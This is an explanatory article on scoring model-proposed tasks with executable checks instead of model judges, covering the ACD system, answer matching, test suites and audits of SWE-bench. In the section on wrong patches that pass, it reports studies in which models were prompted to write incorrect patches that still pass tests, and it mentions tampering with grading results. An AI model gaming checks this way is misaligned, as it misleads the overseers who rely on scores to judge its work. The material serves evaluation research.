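# Executable checks in place of model judges for scoring model-proposed tasks

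## How a model-proposed task gets its score

Evaluating an AI model requires tasks and a way to score its attempts. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers have usually supplied both by writing a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers, and counting how many a model gets right. Benchmarks take a lot of labour to write and cover only what their writers thought to ask. Some researchers therefore have a model invent the tasks. Another model, or the same one, attempts them, and software records what it can and cannot do.

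The accuracy of that record depends on correctly deciding which attempts succeeded. Either a model judge or an executable check can make this decision. A model judge is a language model prompted to judge whether a submission succeeded. An executable check, or checker, is a program that decides pass or fail without relying on a model's judgment. It might compare an answer with a stored one, or run submitted code and check the output.

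*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, February 2025) describes a system, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), that can score tasks with either executable checks or a model judge. A scientist model proposes tasks and writes their scoring code, and a subject model attempts them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both roles in the main experiment. In other runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as the scientist, or Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B served as the subject.

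### The discovery loop

ACD keeps an archive of task families. Each family is a small Python program that contains the data for two tasks, the instructions for the subject, and a score function that turns a submission into a score of 0 or 1. The archive starts with a few trivial families. In each round, the scientist receives the full code of an earlier family that the subject solved, plus summaries of some others, and writes a new one. It can then revise its draft up to five times. During revision it receives the subject's results on the draft, so it can fix broken code or make an easy task harder.

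The next step is a novelty filter. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, finds the five families in the archive nearest to the new one, and GPT-4o decides whether the new family is "interestingly new" compared with them. In the main run, 1,330 families passed this filter over 5,000 rounds. The subject attempts each task five times, writing out its reasoning before its answer, and the threshold for success is 60%, or three attempts in five. A family that the subject solves often enough is recorded as a discovered capability, and one that it consistently fails is recorded as a failure mode. The whole run cost about $450.

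A wrong score can affect both the record and the tasks the scientist proposes later. The example the scientist gets at the start of a round comes from earlier successes, and the novelty filter takes into account whether the subject succeeded.

### Exact comparison and the model judge

The simplest family that Lu and colleagues print is a string-repetition task. Its data are two messages, "Hello, world!" and "Greetings, universe!". Its instructions ask the subject to repeat the message exactly. Its score function is a single line:

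`return 1.0 if submission.strip() == t['message'] else 0.0`

The line removes blank space from both ends of the submission and compares the rest with the stored message, character by character. The same submission gets the same score every time, and anyone can read the line and see why. But the instructions print the message between quotation marks, so a subject that copied the quotation marks too would score 0.

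The other example is a task to write a short story about a child who discovers a secret portal in a forest or an astronaut who meets an alien on Mars. The story should have at least 200 words and a clear beginning, middle and end. The score function sends the instructions, the story and a list of criteria to a GPT-4o judge, and returns 1 if the judge answers yes. The judge checks the word count too, although a simple program could do that, unlike deciding whether a story has a clear middle.

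The scientist chooses between these methods each time it writes a family, and its instructions favor the judge. After describing the function that calls the judge, the prompt reads: "You should use this function unless the task is better evaluated through code." The discovered families range from Sudoku and debugging to legal interpretation and creative writing, so there were many tasks suited to each method. Lu and colleagues do not report what share of ACD's families are scored by code and what share by the GPT-4o judge, but someone could count them because the project published all its tasks.

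### What human raters thought of the scores

To test the automated scoring, Lu and colleagues surveyed people who had used language models before, recruiting them through CloudResearch, a platform for paid online studies. Participants saw a short description of the task, the exact instructions and the subject model's final submission. They then judged whether the instructions made sense and matched the description, how difficult the task was on a five-point scale, and whether the submission was correct. Each task paid $0.25 and had a two-minute limit. The survey cost $329.25 including fees, so it cannot have collected much more than one rating per task.

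The raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Automated and human verdicts on correctness agreed with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean complete agreement. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of automated passes that the humans also passed and the share of human passes that the automated scoring also passed.

Two terms are needed to look behind that number. A false positive is a wrong submission that the scoring accepts, and a false negative is a correct submission that it rejects. With the human verdicts as the standard, *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* gives this breakdown of all submissions:

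| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring: pass | 72.2% | 17.0% (false positives) |
| Automated scoring: fail | 6.4% (false negatives) | 4.5% |

Lu and colleagues describe this as a slight positive bias, which seems too mild. The humans rejected about 21.5% of the submissions, and the automated scoring passed roughly four in five of those (17.0% of all submissions). The F1 score barely reflects this because most submissions were correct. A score function that passed everything would have reached an F1 of 0.88, slightly higher than the real one. The automated rejections were also unreliable, since the humans thought more than half of the rejected submissions were correct.

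As tasks got harder, the success rate judged by humans fell steeply, while the automated success rate hardly changed. Agreement between the two was weakest on the tasks that raters called very difficult. This matters because success on a very difficult task is the kind of discovery the system is meant to make.

Some of the apparent scoring errors will be the raters' own, since two minutes is not long for checking advanced mathematics. The survey also pools families scored by code with families scored by the judge, so the 17% does not measure the judge alone. The results date from 2025, and the models were already ageing. The project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, specifies a GPT-4o from May 2024 and a Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. A current model would probably judge those same submissions better, but it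 would also have to judge harder ones from stronger subjects.

### One model in three roles

In the main run, GPT-4o wrote the tasks, attempted them, and judged the attempts wherever a score function called for a judge. One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight came from a task that was impossible as written. It asks for a description of a solid object from three flat views. Read literally, the front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle of 3 units on top, for a total height of 7. The side view gives a total height of 5, including the triangle, so no object fits both. GPT-4o answered with a square pyramid that measures 3 units from base to apex and 5 units overall, which is also contradictory. The answer passed, and the paper presents it as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The contradiction was missed when the task was proposed, attempted and scored,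 and no part of the system was set up to catch it.

A mistaken belief can also lead a model to approve a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a historical date wrong. It may write a question about that date, answer it with the wrong year, and then approve the answer because the year looks right. The task is recorded as a success because the question, answer, and approval all rely on the same mistaken belief. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) argues that a single model acting as both test writer and evaluator inherits the biases of both roles and may compound them. *Silencer* (2025) found that models can be biased towards themselves on benchmarks they wrote, even when they don't do the grading.

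A different model can serve as judge, but how much this helps depends on whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks among the wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

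Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the other models. This judge inflated the scores of weaker models by accepting wrong answers it shared with them, and lowered the scores of stronger models by rejecting correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The second effect matters as much as the first for capability discovery, since a new subject may well be stronger than the judge.

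Lu and colleagues argue that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one, and a judge that reads a submission may notice things it would have missed on its own. The answer-key experiment does not allow for this, so it probably overstates the problem for some tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) offers partial support for switching judges: models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and checking by a model from another family often helped more than self-checking. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and across two kinds of judge, even when each vendor's more capable version did the judging. Switching judges should therefore reduce the shared mistakes but not eliminate them.

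Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text too highly, is a separate problem, and its size depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or none when models revised text against instructions that a program can verify, and states that the clearest cases occur in the scoring of free-form text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found it stronger or more frequent in open-ended and explanatory tasks. ACD's scientist would normally call the judge for those tasks.

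A judge's performance also depends on the information it is given. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a set of claims to be checked against source documents, all three did little better than chance without the source (0.565 to 0.587, where 0.5 is chance) and much better with it (0.775 to 0.795). Access to the source made more difference than the choice of judge. ACD's judge is given the instructions and the submission, but it is given a correct answer only if the scientist has written one into the criteria. Kumar and colleagues found that such a reference helped on questions with a single answer. But when a correct answer is available, a program can often compare the submission with it, which makes the judge unnecessary.

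### What an executable check changes

Lu and colleagues report a case where a few lines of code would have done better than the judge. The task was to solve 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. GPT-4o correctly answered 1 and −2.5, but the judge failed it. A checker would substitute each number into the equation and find that both give zero. Since a quadratic has at most two roots, it would then accept the list as complete. The result would not depend on GPT-4o's knowledge of quadratic equations. The check also needs no stored solution, so an error by the scientist in solving the equation could not affect it.

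Most checks are less independent than this one. The scientist still writes both the task and the checker, and if it stores a wrong answer, the program will apply that answer every time. A subject with the same misconception would then pass. An executable check removes the judge's opinion from the scoring but not the scientist's mistakes, though these are now in code that a person or another program can inspect and test. Later systems have gone further than ACD, where using code is optional. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, admits only test cases with verifiable answers.

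Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of graders that run code. Its main complaint is that they are brittle: they can reject a valid answer that does not match the expected pattern. How often that happens, and how often a wrong answer slips through, differs between four kinds of check:

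- An answer comparison sets the subject's final answer against a reference answer, the correct one on file, as the string-repetition task does.
- A test suite runs the code that the subject has written on chosen inputs and checks that it behaves as required.
- An end-state check inspects the files, database or simulated world as the subject left them, so that a claim to have booked a flight counts only if the reservation exists.
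- A proof checker goes through a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic.

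## Matching a final answer to a reference

Unlike the single correct answer to a string-repetition task, most answers can be written in several ways. One half can appear as 1/2, 0.5 or 50%, and a list of solutions can come in any order. A checker therefore has to find the answer in the submission, convert both it and the reference to a common form, and decide whether the two are equal.

### From submission to verdict

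A subject that reasons in writing may produce several pages before its answer, so the instructions usually tell it where to put the result. In mathematics the convention is `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training methods, sets out a complete procedure for MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. The program takes the contents of the last box or, if there is no box, looks for a phrase of the form "the final answer is X". It does not fall back on the last number in the text, because a number in the working may happen to equal the reference. If the reference is 12 and a submission breaks off at "which leaves 12 cases to consider", a last-number rule would mark it correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a result in which answer extraction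 alone shifted MATH scores by up to 10 points.

The procedure next normalises the answers by stripping units, degree and currency signs, text wrappers and the separators in numbers such as 10,000, and by rewriting fractions and roots in a standard form. It does this under two separate conventions and accepts a match under either. If the strings still differ but both parse as real numbers, it accepts them when they agree to within 10⁻⁶. As a last resort, it converts both to algebraic expressions and simplifies their difference. If the result is zero, it accepts the match, so (x + 1)² matches x² + 2x + 1. Simplification can run for a very long time on strange input, so the program stops it after five seconds.

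Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give an example where the verdict depends on the type of comparison. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, independently of the others. What is the probability that exactly four have it? There are 35 ways to choose the four islands, so the answer is

35 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5)³ = 2240/78125 = 448/15625.

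The reference is 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672. A string comparison fails at the first character. Stripping units and tidying fractions does not help, since there are no units and the fraction is already tidy. A numeric comparison divides 448 by 15,625, gets exactly 0.028672 and accepts. Exact arithmetic gives the same verdict with no tolerance at all: 0.028672 is 28,672/1,000,000, and dividing top and bottom by 64 gives 448/15,625. With Python's standard fractions module, the repair is one line:

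`Fraction("448/15625") == Fraction("0.028672")   # True`

Strict matching rules are still in use. *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026) treats a LaTeX one-half and 0.5 as different answers on MATH, and warns that this may mislabel equivalent forms.

A tolerance can be too tight or too loose. If the model had rounded its answer to 0.0287, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would have rejected it, and whether that is fair depends on the precision the instructions required. A looser tolerance lets wrong answers through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. For a reference of 10,000, that allows an error of 1, so 10,001 passes. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. Off-by-one errors are typical in counting problems, so a score function for those should compare whole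 numbers exactly.

### How often the comparison errs

Most measurements of these errors come from research on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each answer that a checker accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets and collected 8,000 model answers. GPT-4o marked whether each answer agreed with the reference. Two people also marked a sample of 1,000 and nearly always agreed with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement).

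The study then ran three rule-based checkers on the answers of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was 0.98 or higher throughout. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, was lower and much less even:

| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
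| Verl | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two interpret LaTeX. Outside mathematics, even the best of them rejected 42% of the correct answers. In the mathematical sets, the wrongly rejected answers included 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4". Both equivalences are simple, but a checker can recognize them only if someone has written a rule for each.

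Recall also fell as the answering models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers the rules then misjudge. This is awkward for capability discovery because the most impressive successes are the most likely to be recorded as failures.

Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a lightweight model judge on 500 answers to MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. Some of the 500 answers were incorrect, so it rejected more than 10.4% of the correct ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 incorrect ones, including one that consisted largely of empty boxes. It received the problem and the solution but apparently no reference answer. A current frontier model would probably judge these problems far better, while the checker would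 make the same errors until someone rewrote its rules.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined only answers that a popular rule-based checker had marked wrong, 226,000 in all. Two models compared these answers with the references, and both marked 87,000 (38.5%) as correct. A manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of these false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

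The 38.5% is compatible with a recall of around 0.9, because it is the share of rejections that are mistaken, while recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of those and rejects all 200 wrong ones. Then 80 of its 280 rejections, or 29%, are mistakes. The share of mistaken rejections matters to anyone reading a list of a model's failure modes, since every entry on the list is a rejection.

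Xin audited answer checkers without human or model marking by rewriting 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker should accept every rewrite, so any rejection is an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were different settings of the Math-Verify library, and they disagreed on half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

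The ranking of the four checkers may not hold for real submissions, because at least half of Xin's cases tested whitespace and punctuation, and real submissions contain such variants in other proportions. A simple string normaliser scored highest, at 95.2%, but it rejected a quarter of the rewrites in the category for fractions and decimals, the kind of difference that matters in the treasure problem. Another checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted 87.3% of the rewrites and returned no verdict on the rest because it could not parse them. A score function that turns every crash into a 0 would count those as the subject's errors, so it should record "no verdict" as a separate outcome.

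Averaging over repeated attempts does not remove these errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures on eight answers to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, meaning they tended to occur together. A subject that always gives decimals will fail all five of its attempts if the checker accepts only fractions.

### Letting a model review the rejections

Rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer in these tests, so a natural fix is to keep their acceptances and have a model recheck the answers they reject. The model receives the reference and the extracted answer, sometimes with the question, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. Because the model can only turn failures into passes, neither recall nor the number of false positives can fall.

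Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify alone had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877 on Skywork-OR1. Adding a general model with 1.5 billion parameters as a reviewer raised recall to 0.903 but lowered precision to 0.954. With a reviewer of the same size trained for verification, recall was 0.976 and precision was 0.980.

Overall precision stays high partly because the rule has already settled most cases. Among the answers the rule had rejected, only 52% of the general model's approvals were correct, compared with 86% of the trained reviewer's. Anyone using this scheme should label the passes that came from the reviewer so that readers can treat them with more suspicion.

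Evidence from training is mixed. Huang and colleagues trained a model with the general reviewer, and it averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with the rule alone. Xu and colleagues report pass rates up to 10% higher with their own small reviewer. But when Cai and colleagues used that reviewer to recheck a random sample of the rule's rejections, three of their four models performed worse than with the rule alone. Capability discovery uses verdicts to keep a record, not to train models, so direct measurements of precision and recall are more relevant to it than these training results.

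Another option is to call the model only on cases that the rule-based parser does not resolve, as *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) does for two of its benchmarks. This leaves fewer chances for false positives, but the 45° answer would probably still be rejected because both sides of that comparison parse.

### When a model does all the matching

Many answers are sentences or names, and no set of rules covers all the ways to paraphrase them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, studied using a model for the whole comparison. The subject writes a free-form answer, and a second model, given the question and the reference, decides whether the answer matches.

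On hard MATH problems, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost completely with Math-Verify, the standard in this test (a Scott's π of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 as a judge without the reference. Math-Verify sometimes marks correct answers wrong, so part of this agreement may be agreement with its errors. The study's other test avoids this problem by using human graders as the standard, on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult questions from many academic fields. Modern matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

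A score function that calls a model to compare answers is still a model judge, even when it has a reference. Comparing is easier than judging without a reference, because the model does not have to work out when a treaty was signed, only whether "the spring of 1648" is an acceptable form of the reference date. But the verdict can change with the model version and the prompt, and the model can make mistakes that a program would not. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a matcher on constructed cases, including 114 based on MATH-500, and the matcher got 99.1% of those 114 right. All three of its errors across two benchmarks involved empty answers, which one line of code could have rejected beforehand.

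Chandak and colleagues also point out limits. They did not test subjects that try to fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once. They kept only questions with a unique answer that a reader could work out without seeing the options, which removed more than half of the questions. For some tasks, comparing an answer with a reference is also harder than checking it directly. If the task is to produce a graph that contains a cycle, a program can look for the cycle, which is much easier than deciding whether the graph is the same as a reference graph.

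Multiple choice avoids the matching problem, because the program only has to compare a letter. But it also changes the task, because the subject can eliminate options, test each one against the question, or guess. On the MATH problems, multiple-choice scores agreed with the standard at a Scott's π of only 0.26, and 85% of the errors were false positives. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) posed 198 problems with and without options. The model solved 118 with options and 67 without. It solved 56 problems only with options and five only without them.

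A scientist model would write its own answer options, and model-written options are an especially poor basis for a score. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, whose questions come largely from human exams and where chance is 25%. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo had written additional wrong options and chance is 10%. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model, it reached 61%.

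Guessing alone can also produce a discovered capability. Under the rule of three successes in five attempts, a subject that guesses at random among four options passes a task about 10% of the time, and one that gives the same letter on every attempt passes 25% of the time. With ten options, these rates fall to about 1% and 10%, respectively.

### Where the reference answer comes from

All of this assumes the reference is correct. People sometimes write incorrect references. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, are wrong. Model-proposed tasks usually have no human-written reference. Having the scientist write the answer from memory does not solve the problem of shared misconceptions, but other ways of getting a reference depend less on what the scientist believes.

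One way to get the reference answer is to compute it. The scientist writes a program, the computer runs it, and the output becomes the reference. According to the survey of earlier work in *LongZero* (2026), *Absolute Zero* (2025) trained a model on coding tasks that the model had proposed itself, and used code execution to verify them. Computing the reference avoids calculation errors, and it suits questions about counts, dates or the behaviour of a given program. But the program may answer a different question from the one in the instructions. For example, a task might ask how many four-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10. A loop from 1000 to 9999 finds the right answer, 219. A loop that starts at 0 also counts shorter numbers, such as 19 and 208, and finds 282. The second program runs without an error message, and the checker then rejects every subject that answers 219.

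The scientist can also start from the answer and build the problem around it. It might multiply two prime numbers and ask for the factors, or encipher a sentence and ask for the original. Making the problem is easy even when solving it is hard, so the scientist can set tasks that it could not solve. But a problem made this way may have other correct answers. The product of two primes has only one prime factorisation, but if the scientist chooses x = 5 and writes the equation x² − 7x = −10, then x = 2 is also a solution, and a checker that stores only the 5 will reject it. Substituting the subject's answer into the equation would avoid this. The method is also narrow, since few questions in history or law have an answer from which a program could construct the problem.

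Where neither method works, the scientist can ask several solvers and adopt the answer most of them give. This helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose two solvers each get 60% of questions right, independently of each other. They are both right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. If their wrong answers then coincide 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, they will agree on a wrong answer for 9.6% of questions, and about one in five of the agreed references will be wrong. Coincidental agreement should be rarer with free-form answers, because there are more ways to be wrong. But models tend to fail on the same questions, which raises the share of wrong references. Adding more solvers may not help much, since one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

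Agreement also works worst on hard tasks. In *AERO* (2026), a model generated its own training problems, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell to 35% as the problems got harder over five rounds. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the accuracy of machine-made labels rose steadily over three rounds, but those labels were for an existing set of problems, while AERO's generator kept moving to harder ones. A scientist model looking for the limits of a subject's ability is closer to the AERO case.

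Discarding every task on which the solvers disagree would lose many of the tasks that expose a weakness. The subject should also not be one of the solvers. If the reference is the subject's own most frequent answer, and the subject gives that answer in three of its five attempts, it passes whether or not the answer is correct.

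## Running code against tests

A test suite runs a submitted program and compares its results with the expected ones. Each comparison is a test. Comparing the program's text with that of a stored program makes little sense, because two correct programs for the same task may share no lines.

Suppose a task asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The instructions add that in a list of even length, the median is the mean of the two middle values. The subject submits this:

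```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

The score function contains three tests:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([4, 4]) == 4
```

All three pass, but the function is wrong. It sorts the list and returns the value in the middle, and when there are two middle values it returns the upper one. The third test does use a list of even length, but both its middle values are 4, so the mistake makes no difference. A fourth test exposes it:

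```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

Here the function returns 3. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would not have revealed the gap, because the function's body is one line and the first test already runs it.

The fourth test is fair only because the instructions give the rule for even lengths. If the task had been to return "a middle value of the list", the submission would have been correct and the test would have been wrong. Weak tests accept wrong code because they don't include the inputs on which it fails, while narrow tests reject correct code because they require something the task did not state, such as a particular function name or error message. For example, if the task is to raise an error for an empty list, and the test accepts only the message "no median for empty data", a function whose message is "empty list" will fail.

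### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most measurements of both defects come from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, and its successors. The SWE-bench tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers have since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and submits a patch, a set of changes to that code, without seeing the tests.

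OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, and a patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both. Tests in the first set fail on the unmodified code and pass on correctly repaired code, so a patch that does nothing cannot succeed. Tests in the second set pass before and after the developers' fix, so they detect patches that break something else.

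The tests run in a container, an isolated environment that holds the project and fixed versions of the software it depends on. This protects the host machine from faulty code and gives every submission the same starting conditions. But a faulty setup can determine the score by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) overhauled SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks. For 247 of them, the main defect was in the grading setup or the container. In one case, the container lacked a program that a test needed, so the test runner skipped the test and the grader counted the skip as a failure. In others, the runner started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crashed without running any tests. These cases, too, should get "no verdict" instead of a 0.

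Two extra runs per task catch many such faults. The suite should fail on the untouched code and pass on the reference patch, the fix the developers wrote. Dan and colleagues confirmed both for all 642 tasks in their revised benchmark. They also grade each patch in a fresh container, which blocks one way of tampering with the result by discarding anything else the agent changed on the machine.

### Wrong patches that pass

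Researchers knew about weak tests before SWE-bench existed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus (2023) exposed the problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, by giving them 80 times more tests. SWE-bench has the same weakness for a different reason. Developers wrote its tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, and had no need to rule out every possible wrong one.

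One of Yu and colleagues' examples concerns how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test uses only the password "secret". The collected submissions included 25 patches that did not convert other kinds of value to text, and all 25 passed. They failed a new test that used a password that was not text.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, so Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's other test files too. This alone showed that 7.8% of the patches were wrong.

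PatchDiff is a tool that compares two implementations. For each submitted patch, a language model writes tests meant to pass on either the submission or the reference patch and fail on the other. The tool runs each test 20 times on both patches and discards tests with inconsistent results. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference patch.

A differing patch may still be correct, since the issue may leave a choice open. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, an algebra library that sometimes reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch disabled the check in the setting where this happened, which removed the correct reports along with the false ones. They estimate that about 11% of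 passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the tools' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. Because two-thirds of the inspected cases were undecided, the true share of wrong patches could be much higher.

Later audits, in which stronger models wrote the tests, rejected more. Yu and colleagues strengthened the test suites of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks and rejected 34.4%.

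Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write wrong patches that pass the tests. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. On 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), it produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 14 tasks (28.6%), but on three of them the attacker's only passing patches were the reference fix itself. A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the tasks over three runs.

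These rates measure what the tests would let through if a model tried to get a wrong patch past them, not how often ordinary submissions are wrong. They also count any difference from the reference. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the 12 projects.

Rajan also checked ordinary submissions, including 1,344 passing patches on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark whose makers set out to avoid weak tests. The audits of ordinary submissions give very different rates:

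| Audit | Passing patches examined | What counted against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, SWE-bench Verified | It failed the project's full test suite | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, SWE-bench Verified | It behaved differently from the reference | 29.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, SWE-bench Verified | It failed a strengthened suite | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487, five benchmarks | It failed a new test based on the instructions | 34.4% |
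| Rajan | 1,344, DeepSWE | It differed from the reference, and several model reviews called it wrong | 0.9% |

Different benchmarks and models explain part of the spread, but probably not most of it. Rajan reports that on DeepSWE alone, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts. In Rajan's own tests, nearly as large a share of patches, 542 of 1,344 (40%), gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models then reviewed those 542 patches, and both labelled 47 of them wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of the 47, labelled 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

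So the two audits appear to disagree mainly about which differences are errors. Running code can prove that two programs behave differently, but whether the difference is an error depends on how one interprets the instructions, and in both audits a model interpreted them. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, and without human reviewers it is hard to tell how much higher the true rate is.

### Correct patches that fail

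The best-known figure on narrow tests comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks with broken tests were bound to be common among those a strong model often failed. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum for the whole benchmark because the audit did not cover the other 362.

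In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required specific details of the implementation. One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, take type annotations into account when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description did not mention. For example, the developers of SymPy had fixed three issues at once, and the benchmark described only one but tested all three. OpenAI calls these tests "wide" and the first group "narrow," but both kinds reject correct code because of unstated requirements. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

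Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's minimum of 16.4%, unless Epoch AI would not count some of the faults that OpenAI's reviewers considered serious.

A model can pass a narrow test if it saw the reference patch in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from Django's release notes. A model cannot remember such details from training when the task is newly invented. But when the same model is both scientist and subject, it may still guess the unstated name, because it tends to choose the same names in both roles. The narrow test would then go unnoticed until a different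 subject failed it.

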